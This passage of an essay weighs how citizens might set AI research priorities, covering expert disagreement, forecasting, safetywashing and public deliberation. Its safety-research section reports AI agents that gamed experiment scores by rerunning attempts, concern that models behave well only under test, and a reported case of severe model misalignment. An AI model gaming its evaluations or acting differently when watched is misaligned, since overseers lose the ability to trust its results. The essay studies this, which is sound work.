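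Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens and that the money for reducing the risk will come out of consumption. His result could persuade a government to raise taxes for safety research, but it doesn't show whether the government should take money away from capabilities research.

### Letting citizens choose how much risk to accept

A defender of the division of labour might reply that citizens can decide how much risk to accept while the experts disagree, as well as rate outcomes. Suppose two hikers read that some forecasters expect a storm and others expect sunshine. One goes home and the other carries on. They may agree about the weather and differ only in how much they mind getting caught in a storm.

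This is a choice about values, and it fits easily into Christiano's scheme, since his citizens choose trade-offs and may set limits on what the state does. The difficulty comes when someone has to carry out their decision.

Suppose citizens vote that the risk of catastrophe must not exceed 1 percent. In the original toy model, where the risk starts at 10 percent, the country can meet this limit by giving safety 12 percent of the budget if k is 20, or 23 percent if k is 10. If k is 2, even the whole budget leaves a risk of 1.4 percent, so the country would have to meet the limit some other way, such as by stopping the dangerous work. Officials therefore can't tell what the citizens' limit requires without choosing a forecast.

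Citizens could also try to choose the forecast, by telling officials to be cautious and act on the gloomiest one, but this instruction could lead to opposite agendas. The gloomiest forecast about safety research is that it hardly works, and in the original toy model this is a reason to give it nothing. Someone who believes the same forecast and also thinks capabilities research creates the danger would want to stop capabilities research. Other decision rules depend less on the forecasts, but citizens would have to know what a rule required before they could sensibly choose it.

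Officials would also need to know whose forecasts to count, since someone believes almost any prediction. Christiano would leave this to the expert community. Holst and Molander report the philosopher David Estlund's objection that people will unavoidably disagree about who the experts are. A worried citizen might count a philosopher who has studied AI risk for twenty years, while an engineer might count only people who have trained large models. They would be relying on different forecasts, so they could vote for the same attitude to risk and expect different policies.

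Citizens should probably still choose how much risk to accept, because otherwise officials will make that choice for them. Setting that limit gives the public a larger part in the decision than rating outcomes does, although the result will still depend on the forecasts.

### Letting citizens choose the experts

A second reply is that citizens don't need to understand the forecasts if they can tell which forecasters to trust. Someone who needs a knee operation, for example, can't judge surgical techniques, but she can ask how many operations each surgeon has done. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* calls this kind of everyday judgment "social expertise". It suggests asking whether the arguments make sense, who seems more credible, which side more experts support, who has an interest in the result, and what the experts' track records are.

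These questions closely follow a list by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a novice who can't use her own knowledge of the subject could have good reasons to believe one of two rival experts, and he is cautious about the answer. Elizabeth Anderson is more confident. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge whom to trust about global warming. They can check whether a scientist does research in the field, has a record of dishonesty, and answers objections, and whether the other trustworthy experts agree with her.

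In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that such tests fail when people need them most, in long-running disputes where both sides look respectable. He accepts that people use the tests and often learn from them, but he objects that applying them well in a hard case requires the expertise that novices lack.

Arguments are the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list. A novice may not be able to judge a claim about what happens inside a language model, but she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating himself. Goldman thinks this can be a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a skilled debater can look better informed than he is. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. A company could afford to hire good debaters to defend its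 research agenda.

Counting the experts on each side seems more promising, but the number matters only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman points out that a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru tells them add nothing to the guru's credibility. A poll in which 70 percent of AI researchers expected safety research to succeed would be weaker evidence if most of them had adopted the views of a few famous laboratories. But scientists also have good reasons to rely on each other, as in Levy's example of a biologist who accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Only someone who knows the field well can tell when they rely on each other too much.

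Credentials are easy to check and help rule out people who know nothing about a subject, but they are less useful when both sides have them. Levy notes that the campaign to cast doubt on climate science recruited Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. In AI, citizens could easily find a professor or senior engineer to support either a high or a low estimate of what interpretability will achieve.

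An expert's interests are worth knowing too. An engineer whose shares will rise if his company releases a new model has a reason to play down the danger. But a safety researcher may depend on grants she would lose if funders came to think that the danger was small or that her methods would never work. The engineer's financial interest is probably larger, but that doesn't tell us how far either of them has let their interests affect a forecast, and Levy doubts that a novice can work this out.

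He compares novices who use these tests to experts who judge confidently outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He argues that if a specialist in the evolution of viruses is unreliable about the costs and benefits of a lockdown, a novice who chooses between rival specialists will be at least as unreliable.

Levy's view seems too pessimistic about new disputes. Levy thinks that when one of these tests can settle a disagreement, people have usually applied it already, so the remaining disputes are the ones the tests can't settle. That is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades. But a dispute about a safety method that researchers proposed last year may continue because nobody has yet looked into who is funding whom. The tests can also rule out bad forecasters without showing which of the good ones is right. In the toy model,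 excluding everyone who thinks k is 0.1 would be very useful if they had no good reason to think so.

A serious disagreement may still remain after that, and Anderson and Christiano give similar advice about it. Anderson thinks that laypeople should suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. Christiano doubts that a layperson can justifiably take a side unless almost all the experts agree. This is good advice about what to believe, but it can't settle a research budget. A citizen can go for years without deciding whether interpretability will work, but her government has to decide every year how much money to give it, and giving nothing or keeping last year's budget is also a decision.

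That leaves track records, which Goldman includes because someone who can't follow an expert's reasoning may still be able to see whether the expert's predictions came true. Levy agrees that this sometimes works, and says he can tell when ChatGPT breaks down without understanding how it functions. But experts can disagree even about the past. Levy mentions studies estimating that the 2008 recession caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, and other evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions.

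Forecasts about AI research could have the same problem. If someone predicts that interpretability will "make progress" within three years, her supporters and her critics will probably both be able to claim they were right. Her forecast would be more useful to citizens if she predicted that, within three years, researchers will be able to identify at least nine in ten deliberately deceptive models in a test designed by her critics. Even someone who had never heard of interpretability could then check whether she was right.

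## Can researchers foresee what AI research will yield?

Researchers have found it hard to predict which projects will succeed, and most forecasters have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Little of this evidence comes from safety research, where people often disagree about what would count as success.

### Single projects

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to rank proposals for medical research. Each proposal gets a percentile score, and lower is better. An early analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It found that, among applicants with similar records, grants with scores about ten points worse had 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. The reviewers had apparently noticed differences between the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

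Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 of these grants. They kept only those with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything weaker. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how often other researchers cited the work. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half only about 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

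Both analyses can be right. In Fang and colleagues' data, ten extra percentile points went with almost 100 fewer citations, and a grant needed only 128 to reach the top half. Some of this difference may reflect changes in scoring and citation habits over the years, which they couldn't adjust for. A funder with thousands of grants could still raise its average results a good deal by following the scores, but someone deciding on a single proposal would learn very little from them.

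These results cover only proposals that won funding, so reviewers might be better at spotting bad ones. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared proposals above the NIH's normal funding line with a batch below it. The differences there were not enormous either. Together, these findings modestly support Polanyi's view that scientists can judge work close to their own, although citations measure other scientists' attention, not whether patients got better.

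Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested AI researchers' foresight more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing ideas from published papers and removed the results. A pair might be two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). Researchers who specialise in language models then had to say which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks.

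Twenty-five specialists took part, with five judging each of 45 pairs. The majority was right about 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues also picked the specialist who had done best on each topic, and these five were right only 60 percent of the time. The sample is small enough that a panel with a true accuracy of 60 percent would do as badly as the majority did about one time in twelve. The specialists spent only nine minutes on each pair, whereas a scientist choosing her next project might think about it for months.

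A language model did better after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right about 64.4 percent of the same 45 pairs, 77 percent of the full test set of 1,585, and 63.6 percent of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about. Models without this training did no better than chance. So past results contain patterns that help predict new ones, even if experts don't notice them quickly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models.

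Newer models can make useful predictions without this training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI systems proposed changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Five models predicted how each change would affect the program's score before the systems ran the experiments. Across 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82 percent of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. By a simple statistical estimate, a researcher who tested only the change the model ranked highest would get about 70 percent of the gain from the best change.

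Bansal and colleagues had asked that half of the ideas be designed to make the score worse, which may have made the direction of each change easier to guess. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 captured 94 percent of the variation when the task was to detect abusive comments, but only 39 percent on a task about dog breeds. All five models underestimated the largest changes, which a funder would most like to know about in advance.

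These tests are also easier than the decision a funder faces. A funder may have to choose between research on detecting deceptive models and research on a new antibiotic, and no benchmark compares those the way one can compare two jailbreaking methods. A line of research also consists of many experiments, and researchers choose later ones based on earlier results. A forecaster who predicts 82 percent of single steps correctly would predict a whole ten-step sequence correctly about 14 percent of the time, if her errors are independent. The researchers may still succeed because they can change course after each step, but she has to forecast before they start.

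Spreading the money across many projects helps if they succeed or fail independently. A funder who backs 100 projects, each with a 30 percent chance of success, can expect about 30 successes and would be unlucky to get fewer than 20. But if all 100 depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as that people can understand what happens inside a large model, they may nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. The funder then needs to know whether the assumption is true, and she can't learn that by counting past successes in other fields.

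### The pace of the field

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 about a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

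That test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent is five problems. According to a note under the article, earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two. This would be weak evidence by itself, but the Forecasting Research Institute has found the same error elsewhere. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a tournament that began in 2022. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off.

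The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a similar result from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey asked about the 80 percent time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to measure AI progress. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes four times out of five. The longest time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

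In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks forecasts against 18 months of progress and reaches a similar conclusion. Experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public expected even slower progress. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but Todd thinks that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

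Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more. On a fifth, which tests hacking skills, it was 20 percentage points too low. One likely reason is that some forecasters judged the test to be hard and didn't look at how fast scores were already rising.

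A government could correct for a consistent error by expecting progress to come sooner than the median expert does. But it would have to guess how much sooner, and the experts differ greatly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in FRI's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to the uncertainty that each expert expresses.

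People disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly because they define it differently. FRI's panel considers a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

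The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects major changes much earlier, but it forecasts different events. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could have such a system while AI remained worse than good lawyers or architects at their jobs. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier.

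They have since moved again, after a new METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees with the group's latest update about the chance of a system in 2027 that can fully automate AI research. He puts it at somewhat under 50 percent and presents this as the more cautious view. The same article reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

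A small change in a question's wording can shift a forecast by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a late-2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers whose forecasts depended on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations. The table shows both answers alongside the other forecasts.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, late 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 percent chance by 2042 |
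| The same AI researchers | Every occupation can be automated | 50 percent chance by 2098 |
| Experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, autumn 2026 (according to Zvi) | AI fully automates AI research and development | At least even odds in 2027 |

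The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do every job, yet the dates are 56 years apart. The researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

Which safety research is worth funding depends partly on when dangerous AI systems will arrive. Suppose one team needs twelve years to build a mathematical theory of trustworthy AI, and another needs two years to improve the monitoring of existing models. If dangerous systems arrive in 2050, the first team has time to finish, and its theory may be far more valuable than better monitoring. If they arrive in 2028, only the second team can help.

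To judge what extra money would achieve, citizens need conditional forecasts, not just predicted dates. One such forecast would estimate how likely a reliable test for deception is if interpretability gets another $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested them on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse. Newer systems have probably improved, and FRI is working on a better measure.

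Even an accurate conditional forecast might not be enough to choose a research agenda, because people need to know what the spending causes. For example, governments may spend more on safety after a frightening accident, and more accidents may follow because the technology has become more dangerous. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in years with high safety spending, even though the spending prevented some of them. People can't rerun the same year with a different budget to find out what effect the spending had.

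### What counts as success in safety research?

It is usually easy to tell whether capabilities research has worked, because the new model solves problems that the old one couldn't. Success in safety research is often harder to see, because it means that something didn't happen. Suppose a new method cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent a year to half a percent. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. We would therefore learn almost nothing from ten safe years about whether the method worked.

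Researchers can't wait to see whether a future model will deceive its owners about something important, so they measure substitutes, such as whether a model lies under pressure in an experiment. These substitutes can be informative, but predicting that researchers will improve the test score is different from predicting that they will prevent such deception.

The most ambitious recent use of such tests is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026. An alignment failure is model behaviour that the developers don't want. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that other researchers had already built tests for, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, privacy violations, and hallucination (here, making claims that a given source doesn't support).

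For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to retrain a small model so that it failed less often. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and got a score. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. This went on for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 percent, the method scores one half, because it has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

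The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. Each of the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the best human idea.

That comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but couldn't test and improve it. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts per failure, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct. They add that their volunteers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, may not be as good as the strongest researchers at the leading companies.

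The human results are still some evidence about foresight. Each volunteer had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and together they proposed ideas for seven of them. For three of those seven, no human idea both passed the check on the model's other abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs, by teams of agents or single agents, from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

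The two groups did about equally well. So on these problems, experienced researchers couldn't predict what would work, and the agents succeeded because they could test many ideas using few resources.

Harder problems may not allow this. Some failures might appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each test took a week instead of half an hour, 150 tests in a row would take almost three years. Other failures have no test, because nobody has seen them yet or because they were too mild in weaker models to seem worth measuring. In scalable oversight, people can't reliably judge the answers, so an agent could get high scores for work that was wrong. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to such research.

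They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have succeeded.

A model can also do well in tests and still fail seriously outside them. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic says that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It couldn't identify a single cause. It has since added tests for the behaviour, which should help catch it in future, but it says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

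The August study is therefore good evidence that researchers will keep reducing known failures that they can measure quickly. It gives much less reason for confidence about a model that can recognise tests and behave well only during them, which is the kind people who fear a catastrophe worry about most.

### Telling safety from capabilities

A forecast about safety research also depends on whether the term covers all harm from AI or only catastrophes. The ten failures in the August study include social bias and privacy violations as well as power seeking and deception, so some of this successful research would not count as safety research under the narrower definition.

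Defining safety research by its aims creates another difficulty, because two teams can do identical work for different reasons. One team may want a model to stop inventing medical facts so that patients don't come to harm, while the other wants this so that hospitals will buy the model. If only the first team is doing safety research, a company could double its reported safety budget by changing the second team's stated aim, even if the work stayed the same.

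Safety scores can rise simply because models are becoming more capable in general, so measuring the results instead may be less objective than it seems. A 2024 study, *Safetywashing*, drew attention to safety benchmarks that track general capability. For example, if a benchmark tests whether a model repeats common myths, a larger model may repeat fewer of them because it knows more, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. Its developer could then present this general improvement as progress on safety.

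The higher score would still have some value, because the harm from models repeating myths would have fallen. But capabilities research would have brought the improvement anyway, so extra safety money should go to problems that don't shrink as models improve. Counts of safety papers don't show which papers address such problems, because the papers are sorted by their titles and abstracts.

More recent work tries to separate gains in safety from gains in general ability. Chen and colleagues left out any test on which a model scored close to zero, because the model might be unable to do the task. They also measured general abilities before and after training. Scores for following detailed instructions fell with all ten of the best methods, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases. These drops were within the margin of error, but the check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points. So better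 general performance does not explain the gains in safety, and the methods may have made general performance somewhat worse.

A method can also begin as safety research and end up making AI much more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This appealed to safety researchers because it is easier to recognise good behaviour, such as a kind reply, than to write a rule for it.

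The same training turned systems that only continued text into assistants that do what people ask. It helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted, and the success of such products attracted money for larger models. The method can also teach a model to please the people who rate it, which may encourage sycophancy, one of the failures Chen and colleagues then set out to correct.

Whether this spillover was good or bad depends partly on what would have happened without the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety method cuts the chance that a powerful model causes a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the method also makes such models so useful that companies deploy three instead of one, the total risk rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent. But if companies would have deployed three anyway, the method cuts the total risk from about 6 percent to about 3 percent.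 Two researchers could therefore agree on how the method changes a model but disagree about whether it made the world safer, because they disagree about how many models companies would have deployed without it.

Capabilities research can help safety too. The agents in the August study could do their work only because Anthropic had built a very capable model to run them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. In an early follow-up, a similar team of agents worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a safety audit to 65 percent in about 60 hours, not far below the released model's 72 percent. Someone could argue from this that the fastest route to safer AI is to build better AI researchers first.

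That argument depends on the accuracy of its forecast. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up when models are already helping to build their successors. Agents that automate alignment research could also speed up capabilities research, where results are often easier to measure, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. If so, making these agents more capable would widen the gap they were meant to reduce.

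### What would a vote for more safety research mean?

Suppose citizens vote to raise the safety share of an AI company's research compute from 6 to 15 percent. The company could satisfy the vote in several ways. It could use the extra compute to reduce hallucinations, which would please its customers and show results within months. It could build better defences against jailbreaks, which would mostly protect people from criminals. Or it could work on interpretability or scalable oversight, which might matter far more in a catastrophe but might also produce nothing for years.

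The company would have good reasons to choose the first, since it could report clear progress and would earn back some of the money. The extra compute could go to problems that are easy to measure and profitable to solve without anyone acting in bad faith. If the voters had been thinking of a model that deceives its developers, they would have got very little of what they wanted.

Voters could choose to support only research on catastrophic risks, but someone would then have to decide whether a defence against jailbreaks counts. It does if it stops a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen, but it may mostly prevent minor misuse, such as teenagers getting a model to swear. Voters could instead exclude any work that also makes models more capable, but that might rule out interpretability, since understanding why a model makes mistakes often helps researchers improve it.

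The company might not need to move any compute. If it already spends 9 percent of its research compute on making its models more accurate and better at following instructions, it could reclassify that work as safety research and announce that it had reached 15 percent.

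## What happens when real citizens are informed and asked to set research priorities?

Voters who ask for more safety research may not get what they had in mind, partly because few know how much the label covers. In his 2011 book, Kitcher proposes informing the public through small citizen juries. Their members would be "led behind the scenes" of research, tutored, and sent back to their communities to explain what they had learned and report the reaction. According to Richardson, Kitcher thinks these juries might even arbitrate some difficult questions of science policy.

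Scientific American's *Dividing cognitive labor, sharing a world* (2011) reports a talk in which Kitcher proposed that climate scientists show representative groups of citizens the full range of evidence about warming. The scientists would also explain where denials of warming come from, such as industry-funded institutes.

Kitcher's model for these sessions is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A representative sample of people answer a set of questions, study and discuss the subject, and then answer the questions again. In *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Irzık and Kurtulmus describe how Kitcher adapts this method. Experts first present the scientific consensus and the methods and standards of evidence behind it. The citizens then hear challenges to the consensus, and the scientists reply. Kitcher wants the citizens to keep asking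 questions until they have no doubts left, and to announce a unanimous verdict only if they reach that point.

This suits a question that scientists have largely settled, but not the AI research agenda. Experts don't agree on what interpretability or scalable oversight will yield, so they would have no consensus to present at the start. A panel that kept questioning them until it had no doubts might never finish. Instead of vouching for a finding, the panel could learn why the experts disagree and say what it would like done in the meantime.

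Irzık and Kurtulmus think the plan is too demanding even for climate science. They accept that experts could teach some citizens the evidence for a fairly simple claim in a few days or weeks, but the evidence on climate change may be beyond people who don't know the field. Even citizens who did master it couldn't pass it on to the millions of people who weren't tutored. They could only report that they were persuaded, and their neighbours could then assume that the same tutoring would have persuaded them too.

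### Patients who choose the questions

Medicine has the longest record of letting people outside research choose its questions. The James Lind Alliance started in Britain in 2003, after studies found that the Medical Research Council and research charities were mostly funding drug trials, mainly for cancer and heart disease. It brings patients, caregivers, and health professionals together in partnerships to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. The University of Oxford's *Priorities for Health and Care Research* counts over 130 partnerships that have published a list.

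*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) describes how these partnerships choose research priorities. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians surveys people on what they want to know about a health condition, then sorts the replies into 40 to 70 questions. A second survey reduces these to 20 or 30, and the group checks that researchers haven't already answered them. At a final workshop, participants agree on the top ten. Nobody with a commercial interest in the topic may pay for the work.

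Participants get much less tutoring than Kitcher's representatives would. They learn what researchers already know and hear about each other's experience of the illness, but they get no estimate of what each question would cost to study or how likely researchers are to answer it. For example, the top question on the type 2 diabetes partnership's 2017 list was whether the disease can be cured or reversed, and how. People with diabetes can know that they want an answer to that without such an estimate.

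It is harder to establish whether the lists change what researchers do. Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships, and concluded that the partnerships often lead to newly funded research. But they knew of no formal audit of how many priorities had received money. According to the University of Oxford's *How effective are efforts to involve patients and the public*, the project found that the lists vary considerably in their influence.

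The worst case in the interviews was Lyme disease. Doctors dispute the origin and treatment of its chronic form, and the patients' organisation couldn't find a single clinical researcher to join the steering group. Some researchers seemed to feel the exercise shouldn't be happening. Seven years later, nobody in Britain had researched anything on the list, though people in other countries had shown some interest.

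Other partnerships met more ordinary obstacles. A priority such as reversing diabetes is too broad to study, so someone has to turn it into research questions and find a funder whose remit fits. Funders told Staley and colleagues that the lists were only one of many influences on them. Inviting funders to meetings wasn't enough to win their support, and the partnerships seemed to gain more from working closely with them after the list was finished. Diabetes UK, the charity that led the type 2 partnership, had involved outside partners from the beginning so that they could issue joint calls for research at the end.

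The two people who ran this evaluation had long experience of developing or supporting the partnerships, and the alliance helped them find interviewees. These ties could have made the results too favourable, although they report plenty of failures. A 2025 notice from Health and Care Research Wales, *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*, has since advertised a standing route to funding from the National Institute for Health and Care Research, Britain's main public funder of such work.

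These partnerships are good evidence that people without scientific training can produce a sensible list of questions. They are weaker evidence about the choice between capabilities and safety, because each partnership deals with one condition. Participants in the diabetes workshop, for example, did not have to decide whether to take funding from Lyme disease research.

### Asking the public about a new technology

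In 2009 and 2010, France held a national public debate on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, which was closer to a debate about AI. *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate* (Gaillard, 2013) compares it step by step with Kitcher's ideal deliberation. The minister who launched the debate said he didn't want the nanotechnology revolution to belong only to experts.

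To tutor the participants, the national commission in charge compiled a large information file with help from a panel of scientists and a focus group of 15 lay people. Anyone could add a contribution, and research bodies, environmental groups, trade unions and others added 51. The public meetings were open to everybody, so the participants were not a representative sample.

In several cities, protesters stopped the meetings by force. They argued that the government had already decided to support nanotechnology, and that taking part would make the decision look legitimate. They had some grounds for this, because funding agencies were already inviting proposals for nanotechnology research while the debate was being prepared. The government then said nothing for two years. When it published its commitments in February 2012, the document opened with an estimate of how much the world market would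 be worth.

So the debate had no visible effect on which projects received money. Participants also said little about the projects, because they spent most of their time on regulation, risks and the detection of nanomaterials. Gaillard reports this as one of the main criticisms of the debate. He also observes that public exercises of this kind always concern a single field, whereas Kitcher's deliberators compare fields.

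A British consultation on a narrower question was more successful. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, held workshops in four cities before it settled the terms of a programme on nanotechnology in healthcare. Of the possible applications they heard about, participants tended to prefer those that would help people prevent illness or look after themselves. They were uneasy about devices that would diagnose a disease and release a drug without anyone deciding. The council took these views into account when it invited proposals, but it had already decided to spend the money on nanotechnology.

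The Netherlands is the exception to Gaillard's rule, since it opened up the whole agenda. In 2015 it invited people and organisations to submit questions for science, received about 11,700, and had panels of scholars group them into 140 broader ones. The government later attached funding to the result. But with 140 questions to choose from, most researchers could probably find one that fitted what they already planned to do, so the agenda probably did little to constrain them.

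The British workshops probably changed the most per participant, apparently because the funder consulted people while it could still change its plans, and the same organisation held the discussion and spent the money. Gaillard similarly recommends that one institution in France be responsible for both the public discussion and the choice of research programmes. However, the earlier people discuss a technology, the less anyone knows about what it will do, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma.

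### What people say about AI

There are many surveys on AI, and those that mention safety usually find strong support for it. In spring 2025, Gallup asked roughly 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, or develop capabilities as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, 9 percent chose speed, and the rest were unsure.

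Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 Americans. About 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation.

The majorities are too large for wording alone to explain, but the wording matters. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so the 80 percent would include people who worried only about leaked bank details. The only downside in the question was slower progress, in the abstract. Some people might have answered differently if it had included a specific example, such as a cancer drug arriving three years later. The Future of Life Institute's majority includes people who expect a proof of safety within a year and people who think no such proof is possible, and the two groups would want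 very different research.

Neither survey included a question about how to divide research money or compute. A person could want strict rules and still think that the present 6 percent of a company's research compute is plenty for safety, or want no rules and a lot of public money for interpretability. A government can infer from the surveys that voters would probably forgive it for putting safety first, but not which research they would want it to fund.

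They also record people's untutored views, which is what Kitcher distrusts about vulgar democracy. Deliberative polls are meant to find out what people think once they are informed, and at least one large one has been about AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who answered questions before and after discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Afterwards, most thought it acceptable for a chatbot to draw on a user's past conversations and to seem human, as long as users knew.

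These are rules for using a product. Participants had no chance to say whether Meta should spend money on chatbots at all. None of these exercises, including the budget discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran through AI agents, asked informed citizens how to divide research between safety and capabilities.

It would not be difficult to ask a panel what share of its research compute a company should give to safety. The panel could learn the current share, hear from people who think it is too low and people who think it is too high, and then choose a figure. Tutoring may not transform public opinion, though, and the panel might end up close to where it started, as the South Korean panel on nuclear reactors did. Even then, many members may have changed their minds in opposite directions, and others may hold the same view for better reasons than before.

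### Who can do the tutoring?

A panel on AI would need tutors who know what the latest models can do, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies that build them. Irzık and Kurtulmus are surprised that Kitcher neglects the choice of tutors. If public trust in science has declined as badly as he says, he can't assume that citizens will trust the scientists who teach them. Irzık and Kurtulmus want organisers to choose tutors who have no conflicts of interest, and to tell the panel the tutors' credentials and affiliations. These measures serve the same purpose as the tests of expertise that Goldman and Anderson propose.

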